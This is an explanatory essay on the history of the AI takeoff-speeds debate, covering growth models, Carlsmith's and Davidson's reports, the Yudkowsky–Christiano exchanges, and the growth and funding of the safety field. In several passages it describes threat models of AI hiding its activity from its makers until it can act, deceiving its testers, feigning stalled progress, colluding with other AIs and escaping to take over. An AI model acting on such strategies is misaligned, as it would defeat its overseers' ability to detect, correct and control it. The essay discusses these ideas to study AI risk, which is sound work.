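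In this equation, each doubling of output takes 1/2^B as long as the one before. A one-year doubling directly follows a four-year one only if B is 2. For any smaller positive value, doubling times shrink more gradually, and the curve passes Christiano's test. Apart from the random shocks, the equation therefore produces a slow takeoff for any plausible B.

History fits the equation only roughly. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson used Roodman's data to calculate how long output took to double in each period. The doubling time fell from 539 years in the period ending in 1500 to 223, 83 and then 33 years by 1913, shrinking two- to threefold at each step. Since then it has fallen much less, to 19 years in 2019. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than about 90% of the outcomes Roodman's model would have predicted. Growth over the last 30 years was slower than about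 75% of them, and such a persistent error suggests that the model is missing something.

Davidson's own growth report, published in 2021, asked whether AI could cause such an acceleration. A stripped-down version of the argument starts with output as technology multiplied by labour:

Y = A × L

As long as people do the work, L grows slowly, because a richer world doesn't have children much faster. If AI can do all the work, people can spend a share s of output on building more of it:

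dL/dt = s × Y = s × A × L

The labour force then grows at the rate s × A. Every improvement in technology makes the labour force grow faster, and a larger labour force can do more research, which improves technology further. Davidson thought it plausible that growth in rich countries, about 2% a year since 1900, could be ten times higher by 2100.

These equations apply once AI can replace workers, but they don't specify how long the replacement takes. Growth would jump if it happened overnight and rise gradually if it took 40 years. Economists also worry about work that AI can't do. In the growth model Davidson used later, even unlimited thinking power would raise world output only about fourfold unless technology also improved or the stock of machines and buildings grew.

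### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of the failure scenarios published by 2021 were stories, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and follow plans, and understand what they could do with power over people and the world.

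| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
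| The loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

None of the premises requires a fast or slow takeoff. Speed matters most to the fifth, since people who have already suffered $1 trillion of damage may be able to stop the next disaster if they have a few years. The overall probability would be about 10% if a sudden jump raised that premise to 80%, and about 2.6% if a gradual takeoff lowered it to 20%. Researchers who took slow takeoff as a working assumption could therefore use the report to defend their concern about AI without first winning the argument over sudden jumps.

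Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, called the 5% a blatant case of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Splitting a claim into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, while six at 95% multiply to 74%. People also tend to forget how much more likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the product, but it doesn't show which of Carlsmith's numbers was too low. Yudkowsky's larger complaint was about how such estimates affected the foundation's grants.

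### Davidson's model of takeoff

Only one of the reports, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was about the speed of takeoff itself. It appeared in January 2023, but someone who worked on its software recalled that the basic model and argument were in place by December 2021.

Davidson measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to when it could automate all of them. He weighted each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if companies that made it a priority could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year, and if there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing the task. At the 20% point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

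Like Cotra, he measured progress in effective compute:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

He then divided takeoff into a distance and a speed. The distance is the factor by which effective training compute must grow to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was 10,000, or four tenfold increases, but he considered one to eight plausible. The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows.

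If developers raised it by about half a tenfold step each year, four steps would take eight years. In Davidson's full model, bottlenecks in human research lengthened this to about 12 years, and having AI do a growing share of the research then shortened it to about five. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years.

The model can't produce a sudden jump in ability from a small increase in effective compute, because Davidson assumed that ability improves continuously. The length of the takeoff does come out of the calculation, and it can be very short. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year after the 20% point, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. Dividing distance by speed gives the following times:

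| Extra effective compute needed | Growth of 5-fold a year | Growth of 100-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |
| 100 million times | 11.4 years | 4 years |

Every entry in the table describes continuous progress. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the report, Alexander compared this to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down it.

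Davidson also put numbers on the old overhang argument. A developer who had just trained the first AGI might have enough computing power to run 100 million copies of it as researchers. Davidson guessed that by then, doubling the quality of AI software would take about 4 million years of human research. The copies could do that in about two weeks if they split the work evenly, though he allowed roughly a month. He thought AI would probably go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year.

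His final probabilities assume that AGI arrives by 2100. He warned that they were still changing and that the figure for three months was especially shaky.

| Length of takeoff | Whole economy | AI research only | Whole economy, if AGI needs far less training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

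The last column shows the results if training AGI with 2020 algorithms takes about 10³¹ operations rather than 10³⁶. If AGI takes less compute to train, the compute gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI must be smaller, and developers can close much of it just by using more of the world's existing chips.

For these figures, Davidson widened the model's range by hand, partly to allow for kinds of sudden progress that the model leaves out. In the simulations, one takeoff in ten was shorter than 0.8 years, and he lowered that threshold to about 0.3 years. Even without any discontinuity, he gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year.

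The weakest input is the distance, because nobody had trained AI at either end of it. One reason Davidson thought it might be short again came from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Making an AI model three times larger, with the matching increase in data, takes about ten times as much training computation, so a tenfold increase might be enough. One reason he thought the distance might be long was that people have already automated perhaps 80% of the thinking tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. These two comparisons alone cover most of his range.

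Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date of AGI looks reasonable. He worried less about this for takeoff speed, because there was no common opinion to match and three years sounded "kind of crazy". He also noted that the report mostly assumed away MIRI's concern that somebody might find a much better kind of AI. Davidson considered this possible but thought the evidence from evolution was too indirect to change his estimates much.

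A three-year takeoff in ability might not look like one in economic statistics. Davidson guessed that if people kept control of AI, they would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and the work of reorganising companies. If they lost control, AI's impact could rise very suddenly. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year to the economy. This estimate supports Kokotajlo's earlier warning about relying on economic growth to measure takeoff.

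Christiano expected one or two doublings of world output to take a third or a quarter as long as the one before. That was close to his threshold for a fast takeoff, which was a doubling at least four times as fast as the one before. He gave a more than 20% chance of a doubling more than eight times as fast. Someone who accepted all his reasoning about continuous progress could still have put a substantial probability on fast takeoff.

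### How later work changed the inputs

Davidson's model gave a median date for AGI of 2043, while Cotra's method gave 2053 with the same training requirements. Davidson expected larger budgets than Cotra had, and he assumed AI would contribute to research before it could do everything. This fits Christiano's point that a gradual takeoff starts earlier. Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040 in 2022, partly because of Davidson's work.

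Cotra's largest error was about progress in algorithms, the trend she had studied least and on which she wrote that she had done "very little research". According to her main source, the computation needed to match the image-recognition program AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly practise on a system that doesn't exist yet.

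In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander looked back at the forecast. By then, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that algorithms for leading AI systems were becoming about three times more efficient each year, so the computation needed was halving in under eight months. Alexander attributed the gap between the forecast and this estimate to AlexNet's task, which had become easy and so had less room for improvement than the problems at the frontier. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices had been much closer.

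Cotra's trends combined imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put the actual figure at about 12-fold. Crox entered this figure into Davidson's model, along with an estimate that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. With these inputs, the model's date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to around 2030.

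The correction also shortens the takeoff. Developers need about ten years to increase effective compute 10,000 times if it grows 2.5-fold a year, but less than four if it grows 12-fold, even before AI helps with the research. Every curve is as smooth as it was in 2020, but anyone who used Cotra's trends to estimate the length of a gradual takeoff would have expected it to last more than twice as long.

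Alexander thought the evidence favored Cotra's assumption that progress would follow computing power, since by early 2026 none of the new approaches Yudkowsky had expected had replaced the existing one. But he also credited Yudkowsky with seeing that AI would arrive before the 2050s if either deep learning succeeded early or somebody found a better approach. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argued that Alexander had still conceded too little and that Yudkowsky had been right about the method.

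## The dispute over takeoff and research plans, 2021–2022

In 2019, SoerenMind had asked for a reply to "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky gave one on 14 September 2021, when he read through the essay and typed his objections into a chat server. Christiano joined that evening, and the two argued until after midnight (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They continued over the following weeks, with Cotra, Ngo, Shah, Karnofsky and several others taking part. MIRI began publishing the transcripts in November, including one about forecasting AGI (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021).

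Christiano defended gradual takeoff but still gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody within seconds. Both therefore expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary. They spent hours trying to find something to bet on and only later settled on a small disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

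### Large improvements in valuable industries

Yudkowsky thought Christiano was imagining a path to AGI without any "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for valuable things that people could discover but that hardly anyone knows. Everyone would know which research was worth funding, and rival companies would already be funding it. In a world like that, Yudkowsky said, vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19. In the real world, he thought, somebody might spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He also pointed out that no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

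Christiano replied that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more people do the work when the rewards are larger. The Wright brothers could surprise everyone because their first plane was almost useless. By the time planes mattered to the travel business, a large industry was making them. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and expected the figure to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. By then, he thought, cheap, large improvements would be much harder to find. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending to date were only $100 billion and then $1 trillion arrived in a single year.

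When Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to Go, Christiano estimated the size of the jump that AI Impacts had left unmeasured. Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year. DeepMind rated its best program about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the usual rate but took about five, so DeepMind was 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano thought extra computing power and the method of rating explained some of this lead, and he settled on about ten years, up from his first estimate of five. AI Impacts recorded jumps of more than ten years, so Christiano's estimate made Go a borderline discontinuity, even though he expected smooth progress.

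Christiano could explain the case of Go because few people had worked on it before DeepMind, but translation was harder to reconcile with his view. In a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky a few days later, he predicted that within a few years he would be very surprised by any clever idea worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power. He then checked the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. The transformer had matched earlier systems with roughly a tenth of the computing power for English to French, and about a hundredth for English to German. Christiano was surprised and counted this as evidence against his view. He expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, while Yudkowsky expected more of them.

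Translation was already a commercial product in 2017, although Christiano doubted that companies had invested very seriously in it. The result shows that a small team could still find a very large saving in compute in a useful field. But the largest training runs had recently been growing so fast that a tenfold saving was equivalent to only about one year of growth, and a hundredfold saving to about two.

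Yudkowsky found another apparent exception in EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He later told Christiano that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view for the part of current AI that most resembled AGI. But Christiano's argument was about valuable applications, and few people would pay for an AI that plays Atari. The examples gave Yudkowsky good reason to think AI research still contained secrets in 2021, but they couldn't settle whether large ones would remain after companies had spent trillions looking for them.

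Even heavy investment doesn't always keep competitors close together. Christiano said Nvidia's lead let it sell AI chips for about ten times what they would otherwise cost. Yudkowsky asked how this fitted a world of close competition. Christiano answered that the market had been too small to attract much effort from rivals, and he expected the lead to shrink.

### Regulation and the economy

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would be allowed to speed up the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it. If AI learned to build houses cheaply, planning laws would still stop people from building them. He thought a car that could handle 99% of road situations was almost worthless, because nobody would build new cities where it was the only kind of car.

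Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would turn down better factories, robots and solar panels. Cotra added that the gains could come from barely regulated industries that rarely deal with the public, such as software, chip design and shipping logistics. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and programmers had begun to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model.

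Yudkowsky said that ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world output much, though he was less sure of this. He accepted that AI could matter a great deal if it improved every stage of chip manufacturing. If computing accounted for 2.5% of world output and grew fourfold, world output would rise by only 7.5%, but AI researchers would have four times as much computing power. Yudkowsky said this sounded much more like part of an intelligence explosion than general economic growth did.

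Cotra's examples are the best reply to Yudkowsky on this point, because AI doesn't need to build houses to help produce better AI. Yudkowsky's argument is a stronger objection to Christiano's doubling test, because weaker AI might transform research while economic statistics barely moved, much as Kokotajlo had argued in 2020. Christiano also thought regulation or reluctance could itself cause a fast takeoff. He considered a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused for years to let AI speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

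Yudkowsky also used a version of the treacherous turn to argue that weaker AI might have little visible effect. An AI that could hide 95% of its real activity from its makers would wait, while one that could hide all of it would act, so a small improvement in hiding could produce a very large change in behavior. The argument assumes that the weaker AI already has bad goals and hides them well enough to survive.

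### Whether generality arrives all at once

Christiano suggested asking, for any AI, how long it would take to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. He guessed that the time would halve every year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that needs two years would come about 13 years before one that needs two hours. The slower AI would have finished improving itself long before people could build the faster one.

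Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. Cotra thought the main disagreement was about what happens when self-improvement first becomes possible. Yudkowsky expected the time required for it to drop from infinity to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a very large number and then shrink.

Christiano thought GPT-3 might be able to improve itself after a little more engineering, though far more slowly than humans had. Yudkowsky didn't think it could do so even with a billion times as long. He believed it lacked some core of general reasoning, and that AGI would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. Christiano expected larger models and routine changes to be enough.

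Yudkowsky and Christiano looked to evolution for evidence, but focused less on chimpanzees than on much earlier animals. Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence required only a bigger brain, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. He concluded that their brains must have lacked something that early humans' brains had. Christiano pointed out that brain size had grown faster and faster among both birds and primates, and that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever. He thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size.

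Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had argued that an important innovation occurred between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model didn't require the later innovation in the same way, though he still expected many changes in the brain's circuitry over that period. This concession was important because, if the crucial innovation came tens of millions of years before humans, AI may already have its equivalent, and most of what remains could be scaling. Cotra had also looked for a calculation of how fast humans should have evolved if brain size was what mattered, but found only qualitative statements.

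Alexander sided with Christiano. He disputed the idea that an AI must be able to do all of AI research before it is any real help, pointing to laboratories where interns do much of the work but need a professor for the hardest problems. Interns already have the general intelligence that Yudkowsky thought AI lacked, which weakens the comparison. Codex was a better example because it lacked that intelligence and probably still sped up some research slightly.

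### The use of historical analogies

Bensinger asked why the history of ships and bridges was evidence about whether a much better AI algorithm exists. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had long debated these questions with Hanson, answered that the history is evidence about how people find ideas. Across many technologies, progress has mostly come from many small contributions. A huge algorithmic jump was possible, but it would have to come just as AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and Shulman saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

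In the group discussion that followed, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues tried to work out how much weight such history deserves. Ngo thought it could be useful because different technologies may have something in common, great leaps of insight may be rare in every field, and people may habitually exaggerate how new an invention is. Bensinger thought all this counted for very little compared with even a rough understanding of how the technology works, since nobody in 1800 could have learned much about the power of a nuclear bomb by studying steam engines.

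Shah used history to set a starting probability, which specific evidence could then change. For example, it is reasonable to give less than a 10% chance to the claim that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home, but the chance goes up a lot if Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah started at about 5% for a sudden jump in AI and had seen nothing about AI that should move him far from it. Bensinger thought there was such evidence, because human intelligence had already taken over the world. In his view, ignoring this was like walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

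The two positions are closer than they sound. Suppose someone starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the evidence from human evolution is ten times as likely if intelligence has a sharp threshold as if it doesn't. The odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%, which is close to Christiano's figure for fast takeoff. If the evidence is only twice as likely, the result is just under 10%. The 5% comes from historical frequencies, but the disagreement is almost entirely about how strongly the evidence from evolution favors a threshold.

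Yudkowsky offered his own analogy: he had heard that Steve Jobs could offer almost unlimited money and still not find anyone 90% as good as himself to run Apple. Yudkowsky thought the reasoning behind gradual takeoff would have predicted plenty of close substitutes. Shulman replied that ordinary statistics explain the shortage. If a job requires three unrelated talents, and one person in a thousand has enough of each, only one in a billion has enough of all three, or about eight people in the world.

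Karnofsky had the opposite worry. If he gave a sudden AI breakthrough more than a 5% chance merely because nature might allow it, he didn't see how to avoid doing the same for every start-up that promised to revolutionise its industry. Soares observed that each side seemed unable to use the other's way of thinking without making bad predictions. He described the underlying disagreement as being about whether AI had already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight. Christiano thought it had, with AlexNet in 2012, while Yudkowsky thought it was still to come.

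The participants named some future events that would favor one side or the other. Yudkowsky said the world would start to look a little more like the one Christiano expected once companies spent over $50 billion on a single model, and much more like it at $10 trillion. Christiano said he would take it as evidence for Yudkowsky if AI appeared highly capable but added little economic value. He gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year.

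Readers of the debate moved towards Yudkowsky, according to Alexander. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus lowered their probability that Christiano's doubling test would be met by about four points, to 69%. In a small survey by a reader, Rafael Harth, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Neither was a survey of safety researchers, and the Metaculus users still thought gradual takeoff more likely. But it would be hard to argue from these numbers that the debate made slow takeoff a working assumption.

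### Planning for a gradual takeoff

Alexander concluded that the slower the takeoff people expected, the less they should work on finishing the theory of alignment in advance, and the more they should work on preparing governments and companies to handle a long series of new technologies.

In April 2022, Buck Shlegeris, who helped run the safety group Redwood Research, published *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk*. He argued that if takeoff is fast, the danger may never look much more obvious than it did then, so the few people already worried about it will have to do most of the alignment research. If takeoff is slow, he wrote, many alignment problems will first appear in commercial products, and companies will put far more people to work on them than the safety community could.

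Researchers who expect a slow takeoff should look for problems that companies won't solve on their own. Shlegeris described this work as a collaboration across time with the engineers who will one day be in charge of powerful AI. Those engineers will know much more about their systems than anyone does now, but they may be less cautious or fail to plan ahead. Work that a company is bound to do later, with better models and more staff, is therefore worth less today than it would be before a fast takeoff.

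In August 2022, Karnofsky chose a more specific premise in *AI strategy nearcasting* and *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like the present one. He imagined a company, Magma, that expects to build it within about a year by giving a large model human feedback on many different tasks. Magma has some time to make the system safe, but its rivals aren't far behind. The company can train the model to be honest, examine its internal workings, try to provoke bad behaviour in tests and use other AI systems to check its work. Karnofsky thought the danger was serious but not inevitable.

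This kind of planning depends more on continuity in methods than on a slow takeoff. Magma can learn from existing models because the next one works in much the same way, whether or not weaker AI has already doubled the world economy. A world still much like today's is closer to what people would see just before a fast takeoff than just before a slow one.

Jan Kulveit set out the general reasoning in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). If AI improves continuously, there will be systems between harmless and deadly, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Experiments on existing models are then worthwhile, because the faults in these models are early versions of those in later ones. Developers could, for example, repeatedly test a model for deception during training and stop if it began to get better at deceiving. If ability jumps, the model might pass one test and be dangerous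 by the next.

These in-between systems also make warning shots more likely. Suppose developers have a 30% chance of catching a deceptive AI in each generation. With only one generation before AI becomes dangerous, they will probably miss it. With six, their chance of catching at least one is 88%, if each detection is independent of the others. If all six exploit the same blind spot, the extra generations add little. A clear case of deception would help convince people outside the field and give researchers something to test their ideas on.

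The third use of earlier AI is to help align later AI. People would first align a system about as capable as themselves, then use it to supervise the training of a slightly better one, and so on. Christiano had worked on such schemes for years. Kulveit thought they made much more sense if AI progress was continuous, because a well-designed process would then slow down and give warning if the next step became too large. These schemes depend on AI being useful for alignment research before it is too dangerous to trust.

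A researcher doesn't have to be confident of gradual takeoff to plan for it. Suppose a year of experiments reduces the risk by 2 units if takeoff is slow and 0.5 if it is fast, while a year of theory reduces it by 0.5 if takeoff is slow and 1.5 if it is fast. Someone who thinks fast takeoff has a one-in-three chance should expect 1.5 units from experiments and about 0.8 from theory. Experiments remain the better choice until the chance of fast takeoff reaches 60%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slow takeoff could become a working assumption among people who still took fast takeoff seriously.

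The same reasoning makes it easy for people to choose a premise because it suits the work they already want to do. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people were leaving the likely future for "more comfortable private fantasy worlds". Raymond Arnold, whom Alexander quoted, also thought some people accepted Christiano's view because it let them imagine being useful without a plan for the hardest problems. But Arnold found Christiano's world potentially more frightening, because it would keep changing in ways that disrupted people's plans.

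### The case against learning from weaker AI

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 points explaining why he expected AI to kill everyone. One of the most important is that people must succeed on the first critical try, because if they fail to align an AI strong enough to kill everyone, they don't get another attempt. They have to train it under safe conditions and hope that what it learned still holds under dangerous ones.

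Yudkowsky also argued that building a weak, safe AI would not prevent a catastrophe, because he expected other developers to catch up within a few years. Somebody would need to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He thought any AI able to do that would already be dangerous itself.

Soares described a related problem ten days later in *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn*. He expected that an AI's abilities would eventually generalize far outside its training, letting it master subjects such as physics and bioengineering without much specific practice. Its good behaviour would not generalize in the same way. Failed plans would reveal an AI's false beliefs about physics, but nothing similar would correct its goals. He compared this to humans, who invented contraception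 even though evolution had selected them for leaving descendants. If he was right, methods that worked on every earlier model could all fail at once, when they were needed most.

Christiano answered Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could learn useful things beforehand by deliberately creating small alignment failures, studying them and testing possible solutions. He expected AI to contribute to alignment research well before it could easily overpower humanity. By the time any AI could use advanced nanotechnology to overpower humanity, he thought, earlier systems would have either transformed research already or caused a disaster in some less exotic way. He also thought many ordinary steps could reduce the risk even if no single one was pivotal.

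They disagreed less about how much time there would be. Christiano thought that once AI was having a large impact, the world would probably become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and perhaps within only months.

Nobody in 2022 could test whether alignment would survive the change Soares described. His comparison with evolution supports the claim that selecting for one goal can produce creatures that pursue another. But AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and change their method. Christiano's hope also has a weakness, because the failures that researchers can study safely may not be the ones that matter later.

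### Which of Yudkowsky's points depend on a jump

Kulveit believed that 13 of Yudkowsky's 43 points owed much or all of their threat to the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He listed these points only by number, but his general argument suggests how gradual progress would change each one.

| Points | Yudkowsky's claim | What gradual progress might change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Aligning a dangerous AI has to work the first time | People can practise on slightly weaker systems |
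| 5, 6, 7, 30 | Only a powerful AI can carry out a pivotal act, and people can't safely check its plan | Moderately capable AI may reduce the risk in many smaller steps |
| 10–13 | Lessons from safe training may fail in dangerous conditions, where new problems appear | Conditions change in smaller steps, and mild versions of the problems appear earlier |
| 26 | Understanding a weak AI doesn't stop someone else from building a deadly one | What people learn from the weak AI may help with the next |
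| 31 | An AI that understands its situation can deceive its testers | Earlier AIs try this and get caught |
| 34, 35 | Superintelligent AIs will cooperate with one another and shut people out | People can use less advanced AIs to check one another |

Kulveit left out point 15, that fast gains in ability may break many safeguards at once, although it is more directly about speed than most of the points he included. He also left out several points that would hold at any speed, including that training an AI towards a goal doesn't guarantee it will adopt that goal, and that people who judge its answers can make mistakes.

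One commenter thought Kulveit had claimed too much even for the points he listed. The commenter argued that many of them are about whether AI will be able to kill everyone before it can help people prevent this. It could gain the ability to kill everyone first even if it improved by tiny steps. If today's version can kill everyone and yesterday's could not, an important part of its situation has changed overnight, even if its abilities have barely changed.

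Kulveit replied that people should aim for a world in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. The commenter doubted that this was realistic, because defenders would need to prepare for engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, attempts to trick countries into nuclear war and much else before a hostile AI could carry out any of them. The commenter argued that defenders would also have to obey laws, work with cautious governments and avoid fully trusting their own AI, while an escaped AI would have none of these limits.

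The same commenter imagined a new algorithm that took one day to reach the level of a small child and a second day to become superintelligent. Its progress would be continuous, yet people would have almost no time to react. Kulveit said that developers could still stop the training partway, especially if an earlier accident had made them careful. Another reader answered that an AI with bad goals might pretend to stop improving at about human level until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The first commenter actually expected this stage to last a year or two, and thought even that would be too short to solve hard problems while competitors pressed ahead.

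Kulveit agreed that continuity does not imply safety, and thought gradual progress could make some problems harder. People might align almost every individual AI and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood, a danger he later returned to in "Gradual Disempowerment". They might also give AI the values of the early twenty-first century and then be unable to correct the moral mistakes in those values.

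## New researchers and funding as explanations of the shift

The average opinion in a field can change without anyone changing their mind, if people with different views join. When Barnett described researchers moving towards continuous takeoff, someone replied that the change seemed to come largely from different people writing about AI risk. Barnett thought this still counted against the older arguments, since newcomers who found them convincing would have repeated them. That reasoning works for newcomers who had studied those arguments and preferred others, but some may never have read them closely, and others may have written about new problems because they had trained to solve those.

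A fuller version of this explanation includes funding as well as new researchers. After about 2015, people trained in machine learning joined the field, and machine learning researchers generally expected a slow rise to superintelligence. Donors, above all Open Philanthropy, funded experiments on existing AI systems. Such experiments make most sense if powerful AI arrives gradually. On this account, slow takeoff became a working assumption because it suited the field's new researchers and funded projects, and Christiano's arguments mattered less than they seemed to.

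### The number of researchers

In 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did almost all the work on AI safety and spent about $1.75 million between them. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, and total spending had reached about $6.6 million.

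Farquhar estimated company spending by asking researchers how much of their time went on safety and assuming that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. This method makes the field's growth look faster than it was, because several key people had moved from non-profits to DeepMind or OpenAI, where the same person might cost ten times as much.

The most detailed count for the end of the period is Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, published in September 2022. He listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. He relied first on staff web pages, then on people who worked there, then on names on publications, and finally on LinkedIn. His estimates totalled 277 technical researchers and 86 people working on subjects such as governance, which he rounded to 300 and 100.

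| Technical safety researchers | End of 2016 | September 2022 | Range for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | 10 | 5–20 |
| DeepMind | 3–4 | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 0.5–1.5 | 20 | 5–50 |
| CHAI | Just launched | 25 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | Not yet founded | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | Not yet founded | 12 | 10–20 |

The 2016 figures are Farquhar's, and the one for OpenAI may also include Google Brain. McAleese's ranges are wide, and after readers commented he cut his estimates for CHAI from 30 people to 25 and for MIRI from 15 to 10. The ends of his range for all technical researchers, 99 and 558, assume that his estimates are all too high or all too low. Some of the errors would probably cancel out, so his total is likely to be more accurate than this range implies.

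MIRI, the organisation most associated with the fast-takeoff view, hardly grew while the rest of the field multiplied. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that about 30 people worked on technical AI safety in 2017, so MIRI's seven researchers would have been almost a quarter of them. In 2022 MIRI had ten researchers, less than 4% of McAleese's total. About a quarter of that total, 69 people, worked at organisations founded in 2021 or 2022.

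McAleese also collected other people's estimates, including about 50 technical researchers in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. These aren't directly comparable with his own, because people defined the field differently. Todd, for example, put the 2022 figure at only about 100. But even on Todd's numbers, at least 70% of the researchers in 2022 had joined since 2017. McAleese's model gives a similar result. Its 28% annual growth would roughly triple the field between "Takeoff speeds" and his count, so about two-thirds of the people he counted would have arrived after Christiano's essay.

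In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese found slow growth from 2010 to 2020 and rapid growth afterwards. His figures for the early years are too high, because this version of the model counts each organisation at its present size from the day it was founded. He estimated that about 50 people were in the field in 2015, but someone who was there remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too many. Another reader noticed that he kept raising his estimates for past years, and suspected that some apparent newcomers had been working on safety for years before he counted them.

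Publications grew even faster. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cited a study that counted fewer than 20 new alignment papers and forum posts in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. But the Alignment Forum didn't open until 2018, and posts grew much faster than papers, so much of the increase may reflect researchers publishing ideas they would previously have discussed in private.

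None of these counts covers what people had studied or what they believed about takeoff. The evidence that they came from machine learning is indirect, mainly where they worked and what they worked on. Burden and colleagues describe the field as largely theoretical before 2014 and increasingly experimental afterwards. They also think *Superintelligence* and progress in deep learning helped attract the new researchers and money. Some newcomers may therefore have joined because of the best-known book about fast takeoff, so it is risky to assume that they arrived expecting a gradual one.

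### Open Philanthropy's grants

According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to make AI safety a focus area. That August, it gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million over five years to launch CHAI. Open Philanthropy hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter.

The table lists some of the foundation's main grants. Each amount is what the foundation awarded, often for several years of work, rather than what the recipient spent in a given year.

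| Recipient | Grants | Sum of these |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30m (2017) | $30m |
| CHAI | $5.6m (2016), $12.0m (2021) | $17.5m |
| MIRI, general support | $0.5m (2016), $3.75m (2017), $2.65m (2019), $7.7m (2020) | $14.6m |
| Alignment projects using deep learning | $14.5m (April 2022) | $14.5m |
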